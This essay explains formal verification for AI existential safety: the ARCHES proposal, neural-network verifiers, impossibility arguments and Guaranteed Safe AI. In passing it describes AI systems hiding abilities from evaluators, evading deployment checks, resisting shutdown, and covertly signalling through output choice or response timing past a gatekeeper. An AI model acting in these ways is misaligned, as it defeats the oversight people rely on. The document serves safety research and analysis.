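# Formal verification of machine learning systems for existential safety: the ARCHES proposal and the debate over guarantees

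## What did Critch and Krueger propose in 2020, and what was it meant to prevent?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the proof covers. The statement of that property is called the specification. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed formal verification of machine learning systems third among 29 research directions that might help humanity survive the development of advanced AI. Andrew Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and David Krueger was at the Mila institute in Montreal. The proposal takes up about two of the paper's more than one hundred pages and relies heavily on concepts developed earlier in the paper.

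A toy example shows how proving differs from testing. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, imagine a programmer who needs the slope of the function log(1 + eˣ) and writes a program that returns 1/(1 + eˣ). The correct answer is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). A test at x = 0 returns ½, which happens to be right. A test at x = 1 would reveal the error, because the program returns about 0.27 instead of about 0.73, but the tester has to think of trying that value. The programmer could instead try to prove that the program is right for every x, using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. The proof would fail because it requires 1/(1 + eˣ) to equal eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is true only at x = 0. That unproved equation also shows the programmer what the program should have returned.

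On his web page for the report, Critch calls it "very far from an authoritative or final statement". He and Krueger discussed how each of the 29 directions might backfire. They did not rank the directions or try to show that AI is likely to cause extinction.

### Prepotence, misalignment and the developers who miss them

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if it meets two conditions. First, deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all its members agreed to try. Merely altering the transformation does not count as stopping it.

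Critch and Krueger preferred the idea of prepotence to the more familiar "superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They reasoned that a system might be unstoppable without being generally intelligent, just as a virus can destroy a far more intelligent organism by outpacing its immune system. An AI system might be prepotent if it copied itself and consumed resources fast enough, if it was exceptionally good at manipulating governments, or if it outperformed the world's scientists and engineers.

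Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned only if its deployment would bring about conditions that humanity cannot survive. A prepotent system that made everybody miserable but kept them alive would not count. This definition of misalignment is narrower than the usual one, since most researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making a system behave in accordance with the values of some person or group.

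Critch and Krueger argue that a prepotent system built without any effort to make it safe would most likely be misaligned, in the sense that humanity would not survive it, just as people would most likely not survive on a planet picked at random. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow band of temperatures, and machines mostly do not. A large change to the planet that nobody can halt will probably break one of these conditions if it goes on long enough. AI systems are not built at random, however, and Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. They do not try to estimate how much would be enough.

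They then sort the routes to such a catastrophe by what the developers knew. If a single team was responsible for the system and failed to see before deployment that it was or would become prepotent, the catastrophe is a case of unrecognized prepotence (type 1b). If the team recognized the prepotence but not the misalignment, it is a case of unrecognized misalignment (type 1c). The other types cover systems that no single team was responsible for, and teams that recognized both problems and either lost control of the system or released it deliberately. Unrecognized prepotence makes unrecognized misalignment more likely, because a team that underestimates its system has designed its safety measures for a weaker one. A system can also become prepotent only after its release, so an accurate assessment at release may not be enough.

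### The experiment nobody can run

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, starting with one person delegating to one AI system. That person has to understand how the system works and what it will do, which they call comprehension. The person also has to convey what the system should do, and to keep or regain control when understanding and instruction fail. Formal verification (Direction 3) comes under comprehension, along with transparency, calibrated confidence reports and AI-assisted deliberation (Directions 1, 2 and 4). Critch and Krueger say that work on each of the other three could reduce risks of types 1b and 1c. For formal verification they write only of systems that could result in "prepotence and/or misalignment", though this is hard to read as meaning anything other than those two types.

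Critch and Krueger's argument begins with a question that a developer would want to answer before releasing a powerful system: "will this system overthrow human society after it is deployed?" Deploying the system would answer the question, but if the answer were yes, it would be too late for anyone to act on it. So the developer has to find out the answer without deploying the system.

Engineers in other fields routinely do this. People who build bridges and rockets test the components, but they also use established physics to argue how the components will behave together. ARCHES gives the simple example that if one force stays below 100 newtons and another below 200, the two combined stay below 300. Writing the argument out also lets a reader identify the assumptions, such as the 100-newton limit, whose failure would bring the bridge down. Critch and Krueger expect institutions that worry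 about AI risk to demand arguments of this kind as systems grow more powerful. They compare such institutions to a venture capital firm, which wants a contract before it invests, even if a start-up points out that nobody has swindled the firm yet.

Testing is still necessary. Critch and Krueger open the section by saying that experiment and proof may both be useful for any safety criterion one could want, but they call relying entirely on tests "perhaps even reckless." In the bridge example, the proof establishes what follows if the forces stay within their limits, but somebody still has to measure the forces.

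The comparison is weak in one respect, because bridge builders can use physics to determine which quantities matter and how they combine, while there is no comparable theory of how an AI system affects a society. Russell and colleagues (2016) had already described a version of this problem in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Programmers define the correctness of ordinary software relative to a fixed and known model of the machine it runs on, but AI systems, especially robots, operate in environments that their designers only partly know. Direction 3 offers no solution to this problem, and the later proposals for guaranteed safe AI are largely an attempt to provide one.

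### Systems that behave differently under test

ARCHES gives a second reason to distrust tests in its account of unrecognized prepotence. A system may behave in ways that hide the full extent of its abilities from the people assessing it. Critch and Krueger describe two ways this could happen. Developers who discard every system that shows a dangerous ability may unintentionally select for systems that have the ability but do not show it. Or a system capable of planning and social reasoning may learn, in pursuit of whatever objective it has, to work around the measures that would keep it from deployment. They say this second problem, which one could call deception, arises whether or not anyone attributes intentions to the system.

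In 2020 this worry was hypothetical. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, drawing on the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But a model that suspects it is being evaluated may not behave differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling OpenAI's agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling them what it was supposed to measure shifted their results substantially.

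The authors do not connect this worry to Direction 3, but the connection is easy to make. Write f for the system, X for the set of inputs it might receive, and P for the property that its outputs should have. A proof establishes that

for every x in X, P(x, f(x)) holds.

A test checks the same condition for a sample of inputs. If the system responds to signs that it is being tested, the tester's sample may include only the inputs in X that look like tests, whereas the proof also covers those that do not. The system also has no chance to behave better for the proof, because proving something about f does not require running it.

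This advantage applies only if X includes the inputs the system will receive after release and P captures what people are afraid of. A proof that an image classifier tolerates small changes to a picture holds whether or not the classifier can detect tests, but it has no bearing on whether some other system is hiding an ability to manipulate people.

### What Certigrad proved

Most of the work that Critch and Krueger cite concerns trained networks, for example methods for bounding a network's outputs or for proving or refuting statements about it. They also cite Certigrad, a program that trains machine learning models. Selsam, Liang and Dill wrote it in an existing proof assistant, Lean, and proved that its central procedure is correct. Critch and Krueger misleadingly credit them with developing an automated proof assistant that generates proofs about system performance.

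Training adjusts a model's parameters little by little so as to reduce some measure of cost. For this the program needs the gradient, which describes how the cost changes as each parameter changes. If the model involves random choices, the program can only estimate the gradient from random samples. The theorem that Selsam and colleagues proved is that these estimates are right on average:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

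Here g is the model's network of calculations, θ is its parameters, X now stands for the values that the calculations and random draws produce, and bprop is the procedure that estimates the gradient. E is an average over the random draws, and ∇θ is the true gradient.

Errors in such code are hard to find by testing, because noisy data, a poor design or rounding errors can also make a model train badly. Selsam and colleagues mention a training failure in Theano, a machine learning library that had been in development for almost a decade. Its developers had to run various experiments before they could agree that the failure was most likely a bug. Selsam and colleagues made two mistakes of their own when they wrote a faster version of Certigrad's procedure, and they found both when they tried to prove it correct. They also found that their specification had left out conditions, such as the requirement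 that every node in g have a unique identifier. Certigrad was still fast enough to use. On a small model of handwritten digits, it reduced the loss at the same rate as the standard library TensorFlow and took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

The theorem therefore applies to the training code, not to the trained model, which could be useless or dangerous even if the program estimated every gradient correctly.

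Even as a theorem about code, it rests on unproved assumptions. The proof treats numbers as infinitely precise, while the running program rounds them. The program uses Eigen, an ordinary software library, for matrix arithmetic, and Selsam and colleagues assume that Eigen's operations match the ones they reasoned about. They also assumed many standard facts of mathematics instead of deriving them, which requires care because the rule x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not zero, is enough to prove that 0 = 1. Their first draft deliberately left out some conditions of this sort to save effort, and they added them later.

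Critch and Krueger discuss part of this dependence as the trusted computing base, the software and hardware that must work correctly for a proof's guarantee to hold. It includes the compiler, which turns the programmer's code into instructions for the machine, and the program that checks the proof. A fault in either can invalidate the guarantee even if the mathematics is correct. Lean checks each finished proof with a small, separate program that many developers have scrutinized, so nobody has to trust the much larger software that helped construct it. For the rest of the trusted base, Critch and Krueger cite Kumar and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that a very small base is feasible if programmers adjust how they work, and give the compilers CakeML and Œuf as examples.

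### Who writes the specifications, and who gets to see them

Methods like these need a specification to work on, and nobody had one for the survival of humanity. Critch and Krueger say that society-scale safety criteria may need input from other research directions, and they name human belief inference (Direction 7), human cognitive models (Direction 8) and rigorous coordination models (Direction 13). They do not explain how these would combine into a formal statement. Their definition of misalignment also leaves a question open. It depends on whether a system would "bring about" unsurvivable conditions, and in a footnote they ask whether system A has done so if it builds system B and B does the damage. They note that any scientific claim that a system is safe in this sense would have to settle that question.

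Critch and Krueger worry that even if good specifications existed, giving developers all of them would cause problems. They compare this to machine learning, where researchers test a classifier on data held back from training because it can fit its training data closely and still do badly on new data. Similarly, developers who have every specification can, by accident or design, fix only the faults that automatic checks catch and leave the rest. Critch and Krueger treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. When the stakes are very high, they want some criteria always kept out of the design process and used only for the final decision about deployment.

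A proof that a system satisfies ten specifications is valid even if its developers read the specifications first. But if they did, it is less reasonable to infer from the proof that the system is also safe in ways the specifications don't cover, and a decision about deployment depends on that inference.

Withholding checks from developers also creates a practical difficulty, which Critch and Krueger do not discuss. Selsam and colleagues got their proof by doing the opposite. They wrote the specification first, started with a placeholder program that returned zero, and used the proof to guide how they wrote the code. If verification is generally easier when developers build a system around its specification, a system may fail a withheld check only because no one can find a proof, and the assessors would not know whether they had found a fault.

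Critch and Krueger give two further warnings about all the research on delegating to a single system. The first is that if competing institutions are close to building prepotent AI, better safety tools may make each of them more willing to deploy it. The second is that methods that work on today's systems can set misleading precedents, creating false confidence about stronger systems. Their example is switching off a malfunctioning machine, which is sensible until food distribution depends on the machine or the machine carries out plans to prevent the shutdown. Similarly, a run of successful proofs about small, harmless systems could lead a developer to put the same trust in a much weaker guarantee about a dangerous one.

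## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

A trained network, the subject of most of the research behind Direction 3, is a fixed function f. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats this layer by layer. To verify the network, somebody chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs and tries to prove that

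for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

With an image classifier, X could contain every picture that differs only slightly from one photograph of a stop sign, and Y every output that ranks "stop sign" first. There are too many such pictures to run through the network one at a time, so a verifier has to analyze them all together.

### Bounding and splitting

The nonlinear function in most of this research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two of them:

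y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1].

Suppose someone wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. The network computes the absolute value of x, so the property holds by a wide margin, but a verifier has to prove this from the weights.

The method that needs the least computation bounds each unit separately. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges puts y in [0, 2], which does not prove that y is at most 1.5. The method is still sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is true, but the bound is loose because it allows for both units reaching 1 at once, which cannot happen for any single x.

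Splitting on the sign of x makes the bounds on y exact. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is zero and y = x, so y lies in [0, 1]. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is zero and y = −x, which also lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, computes bounds, splits into cases wherever they are too loose, and repeats. If the property were instead that y is at most 0.9, splitting could not prove it, and testing x = 1 would refute it, since y = 1 there.

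One split settled both units here because both depend on the sign of x. In general, each unit whose input could have either sign may need its own split, so k undecided units can require up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion when k is 30.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. A verifier can keep a straight line that each unit's output never exceeds, instead of a range. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is never more than (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and y is at most 1, with no splitting. In deep networks, the lines fit less closely with each layer, so the verifier has to split again.

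### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and outputs advice to hold course or turn. Earlier specialised tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The paper proves, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if it is close and on a collision course.

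Treating all 300 units as undecided would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, corrects these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only when the corrections do not resolve the inconsistency. Many units needed neither correction nor splitting.

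Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but every known general method for finding one, or ruling one out, can take exponentially long. The problem is this hard because ReLUs can encode logical formulas. Given a formula of true-or-false variables, one can build a network whose output reaches 1 on a permitted input only if some assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

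Researchers have compared their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about the aircraft networks in under two minutes each. The original runs had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The rate falls to 91% without the 1,080 problems that concern tiny text classifiers. The people who propose the problems also select them and often leave out the easy ones, so neither rate measures how often a verifier would succeed on a network in ordinary use.

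| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | about 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advisories | about 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*Results of α,β-CROWN on five of the 24 main-track benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues. Parameters are the numbers that training sets, mostly weights.*

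How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, which presumably leaves most units' signs fixed. The transformers, which are small networks of the same type as those behind language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs. Their designers had already cut them down to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In each of 200 cases, α,β-CROWN had to determine whether changing every colour value by at most one step out of 255 could alter the classification, and it left 77 unresolved.

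Verifiers are programs and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count each tool's incorrect results, which include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts. The winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Agate had 955, which its developer blames partly on a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

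These counts include only errors that somebody could detect. If one tool reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, the organisers accept the proof. The tenth-placed tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. That could be a real advance or a bug, and we cannot tell which from the benchmark, because its designers had removed the cases where they could find a counterexample. Two other benchmarks address this with formulas whose answers are known in advance and with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Verifiers could address it more thoroughly by outputting proofs that a small separate program can check, as Lean does, but Ladner and colleagues call that a longer-term goal.

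### Language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly altered pixel. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead shift the lists of numbers that represent words inside GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Their shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word or word fragment, so the set X contains no text other than the original.

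Zhang and colleagues certify which word an attention head inside the model weights most heavily. An attention head is a component that selects the words the model draws on. Earlier researchers had classified two heads in the first layer as detectors of repeated words. Under an even smaller shift, Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head kept its target on all 60 test prompts, but they could certify this for the other head on only one prompt. These first-layer results are proofs. They also describe their results for the whole network as sound, but those are not proofs, because they estimate part of the error by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor.

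Verification can handle larger models if X shrinks to a single prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to one prompt passes a given automatic check. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or word fragment. BEAVER follows the most likely continuations, checks each finished response, and adds up the probabilities of those that pass and those that fail. If the passing responses total 0.3, the failing responses total 0.2 and the remaining 0.5 is unexplored, the true probability of passing is between 0.3 and 0.8.

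The method covers models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and takes about two minutes per prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B, it certified that 279 of 300 adversarial prompts have more than a 10% chance of producing a toxic response. Random sampling with the same budget certified only 34 of the prompts. However, the responses were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation required grows quickly with length. The results also rely on Detoxify, a separate trained classifier, to determine which responses are toxic.

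Llama-3.3-70B has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG16 and roughly 900,000 times as many as the competition's transformers. The strongest models are presumably larger still, though the companies that build them rarely publish their sizes. So proofs that cover a whole set of inputs exist for networks far smaller than a frontier model, and the bounds for models closer to that size cover one prompt and a few dozen tokens.

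### Why a robust network may still be misaligned

Most of the competition's problems concern robustness, which means that the output stays the same, or nearly the same, across a small region of inputs. Even if a verifier could prove robustness for a frontier model, the proof would not show that the model's outputs are correct or safe. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is robust around that picture if it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered version. A language model that reliably gives disastrous advice would also count as robust.

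The regions also surround inputs that the developers chose, and unrecognized misalignment may well appear on inputs far from those. Whether humanity survives depends on what the network's outputs cause, which the weights alone do not determine.

The competition's text classifiers show that the property being checked can differ from the aim even when the aim is modest. One classifier should recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, however the user phrases it. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each question, used a separate language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and took X to be the smallest box containing all the lists. For this classifier and a similar one for medical questions, α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence. A successful proof does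 not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or a rewording that falls outside the box.

### Rounding errors

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects to proofs about weights. He calls weights "completely intractable to reason about", even in a model with only a few billion of them. He adds that proofs that treat a computer's rounded floating-point numbers as real numbers will be "completely irrelevant" to the actual model. He offers no measurements for either claim.

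The competition results largely support the first, if "reason about" means proving something over a wide range of inputs. BEAVER handles models with billions of weights, but it runs them rather than analysing the weights.

The second claim describes a real problem. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A proof about real numbers treats the two calculations as identical, but different chips and software libraries may add up the same network's numbers in different orders. Verifiers round as well. Katz and colleagues, for example, used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex for speed.

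Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because of rounding. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfied the specification with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network on a fixed software version. They concede that this run also involves rounding, and that any verdict on a borderline case depends on the implementation.

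Those disputes concern outputs extremely close to the limit, so "completely irrelevant" goes too far. In the earlier example, y stays below 1.5 by a margin of 0.5, and rounding errors on such numbers are millions of times smaller. But somebody still has to prove that the margin is large enough, particularly if the network comes from an untrusted source, because its weights might have been chosen to exploit rounding. The usual remedy is to widen every bound to allow for the worst possible rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor, not on the graphics hardware that makes verifiers fast.

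### Does understanding a network shorten the proof?

Branch-and-bound does not use any understanding of what a network's weights do. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested an alternative, which they called compact proofs. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, worked out how the networks did it, and used that explanation to prove a minimum accuracy without trying every input. Shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. But each unexplained part of the network adds a small error with no pattern to it, and a proof that assumes the worst case for every such error soon becomes too weak to be useful.

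*BlockCert* (2025) runs into a related problem with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. It replaces blocks of the model with extracted versions, and a theorem checked in Lean bounds the total error in terms of each block's error and how much later blocks can magnify it. But the block errors are measured on a set of test prompts, and the limits on magnification are partly assumed. The paper explicitly does not claim "a formal guarantee for all possible inputs".

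### Do impossibility theorems rule it out?

Some writers argue that better tools will not help, because verifying advanced AI is mathematically impossible. They often start from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

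It is still possible to prove things about particular programs. A fixed network with bounded inputs is much simpler than an arbitrary program, because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs and could in principle try them all. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible inputs. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed, which NP-completeness describes and which varies enormously between networks.

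Steve Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark proposed building provably safe systems, also argues that engineers never have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems so that verification is possible. This is convincing for ordinary code. Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the 2026 competition that was trained this way classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where ordinary networks manage well over 90%, and a verifier could certify the correct answer under tiny changes for 66%. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the certified share fell to 60% because more of the checks ran out of time.

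Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that, under their definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is "trusted" if people assume it is safe. It is an "AGI" if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

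The simplest version of the proof uses an AI system A, which judges whether programs eventually stop, and a program G, which runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G stops, G runs forever; otherwise G stops immediately. If A is safe, it can never output that G stops, because doing so would make the output false. G therefore stops, and anyone who trusts that A is safe can prove this, but A cannot output that answer.

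The same trick works on people. If you ask an honest person "will you answer no to this question?", neither yes nor no is truthful, though an onlooker can see that the person will have to stay silent. Panigrahy and Sharan show that a verifier that never errs must sometimes abstain on contrived cases. If developers deploy only what the verifier certifies, abstaining reduces usefulness somewhat but does not reduce safety. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions could allow all three properties together. Their definition of "safety" concerns false statements, so the theorem does not directly address whether a system harms anyone.

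*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an AGI as a system that can compute anything a computer can and can rewrite itself without limit. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of all such systems without errors, without omissions and in reasonable time. He accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, although the computation may be impractically long. His second result is that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He derives this from Rice's theorem, and it shares that theorem's limitation, since it concerns every possible system and modification. A developer could still build a system that accepts only modifications that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita counts such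 restrictions as sacrifices, typically of generality, so he disagrees with Omohundro less than his title suggests.

His emphasis on change does matter for networks as companies use them now, because a proof about f holds for one set of weights. Further training produces a different function, and the property then needs a new proof.

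## Can a proof cover what an AI system does in the world?

A verifier might prove that a network controlling a dam only issues one of five commands. Whether one of those commands floods a town depends on the gates, the river and the people downstream, and the network's weights contain none of these. Two proposals, from 2023 and 2024, try to make proofs cover such effects in the world.

### Machines that demand a proof

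In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) assume that AI systems will eventually hack computers as well as the best human hackers, and that some will be malicious or work for malicious people. So besides making individual AI systems behave well, they want the surrounding machines to carry out only actions that come with a proof that they obey the rules.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies mainly on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The recipient does not have to trust the program's author, because a checker can verify the proof first. Tegmark and Omohundro would add chips that cannot run any other code, and "provable contracts", which are rules that secure hardware enforces before a drone or a DNA synthesizer acts. In their example, terrorists use AI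 to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and release it from drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any of these stages.

The scheme works only because proofs are much easier to check than to find. The checker can be a small program, as with Lean, and a checker for Metamath, another formal language for mathematics, needs only about 300 lines. An untrusted AI system can then write the code and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker.

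Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most deployed code will not be neural networks. Networks would discover an algorithm, and other AI tools would translate it into ordinary code that is easier to verify. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as Python code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. But programmers already knew how to write code for addition, and machine learning is most useful for tasks they don't know how to program. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

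Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. They base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which establishes that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it. This is correct for a fully described finite machine, where one could in principle check every state. But a property may hold even though nobody has found the proof, and the theorem applies to a physical device only if the axioms describe the device correctly. They argue more persuasively that an adversary can fake evidence that a system is safe but cannot produce a valid proof of something false.

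### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) grouped this proposal and several related ones under one name. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, but its claims are more moderate. A guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible, and there may be other ways to get a guarantee. The authors point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since brought the figure below 0.4%.

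A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself. The world model describes what the AI's actions do to its surroundings. Given a state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the exact odds, and may know only, for example, that a part fails between 1% and 3% of the time. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the AI's way of acting in that model, such as the probability that nobody is hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result is in an acceptable range.

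Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a tank 10 metres deep. In the world model, the water rises by 0.1 to 0.3 metres a minute when the pump is on and does not rise when it is off. The specification is that the water never goes above 10 metres. The system reads the level once a minute and runs the pump for the next minute only if the level is below 9.5 metres. The water can reach at most 9.5 + 0.3 = 9.8 metres while the pump is on, so the tank never overflows in the model.

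Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
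| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated search for failures, using the AI's internal states | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

*Selected levels from the scales of Dalrymple and colleagues.*

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 cover tests and automated searches for failures. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, but when it is stopped, nobody knows how much it has missed. Level 8 adds a formula for how much it could have missed. For example, if there are a million equally likely inputs and the verifier has cleared 990,000 of them, the chance of failure is at most 1%. At level 9, the verifier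 produces a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a complete proof.

### Why the AI can stay opaque

A verifier that can check an AI system's outputs does not have to analyse the system itself. Suppose the tank holds 8 metres of water and an inscrutable network proposes a pumping schedule for the next ten minutes. Six minutes of pumping would raise the water to at most 9.8 metres, and seven could raise it to 10.1. A checking program can therefore accept schedules with up to six minutes of pumping and reject the rest, without using any information about how the network produced them. Omohundro calls such a program a gatekeeper. It lets an output take effect only if the output comes with a valid safety certificate.

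Guaranteed Safe AI avoids the difficulty of verifying a large network's weights. Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that verifying the weights is intractable, but she considers this irrelevant because the guarantees are not about the weights. Ammann, one of the 17 authors, wrote the response to defend the approach.

A gatekeeper still leaves the AI system some freedom. If 1,024 different schedules would pass, the choice among them could carry a hidden message of 10 bits. Ammann suggests demanding a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For the many practical problems with more than one good solution, she suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry. A commenter on her post adds that the time the system takes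 to answer could also carry a message.

### What an imperfect model costs

Any such guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in it. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and a proof shows that the AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, meets the specification in the model for n steps. Then the policy should meet it in the real world with probability at least

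(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.001, this is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000 steps. To reach 0.99 over 1,000 steps, e would have to be about 0.00001.

Somebody has to estimate e from evidence about the world, because the verifier does not provide it. The estimate has to hold for the actions that the AI system chooses, and a capable planner could make that harder. If the planner compares thousands of plans and the model is wrong about a few of them, it may choose one of those few because the model's error makes that plan look best. An error rate measured on ordinary plans would then be too low.

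### Proofs are about models

Many of the objections Ammann answers come from a critique by Andrew Dickson, who gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a short circuit or a defective transistor would not make the software fail. Hatfield-Dodds likewise objects that adding a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to work on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

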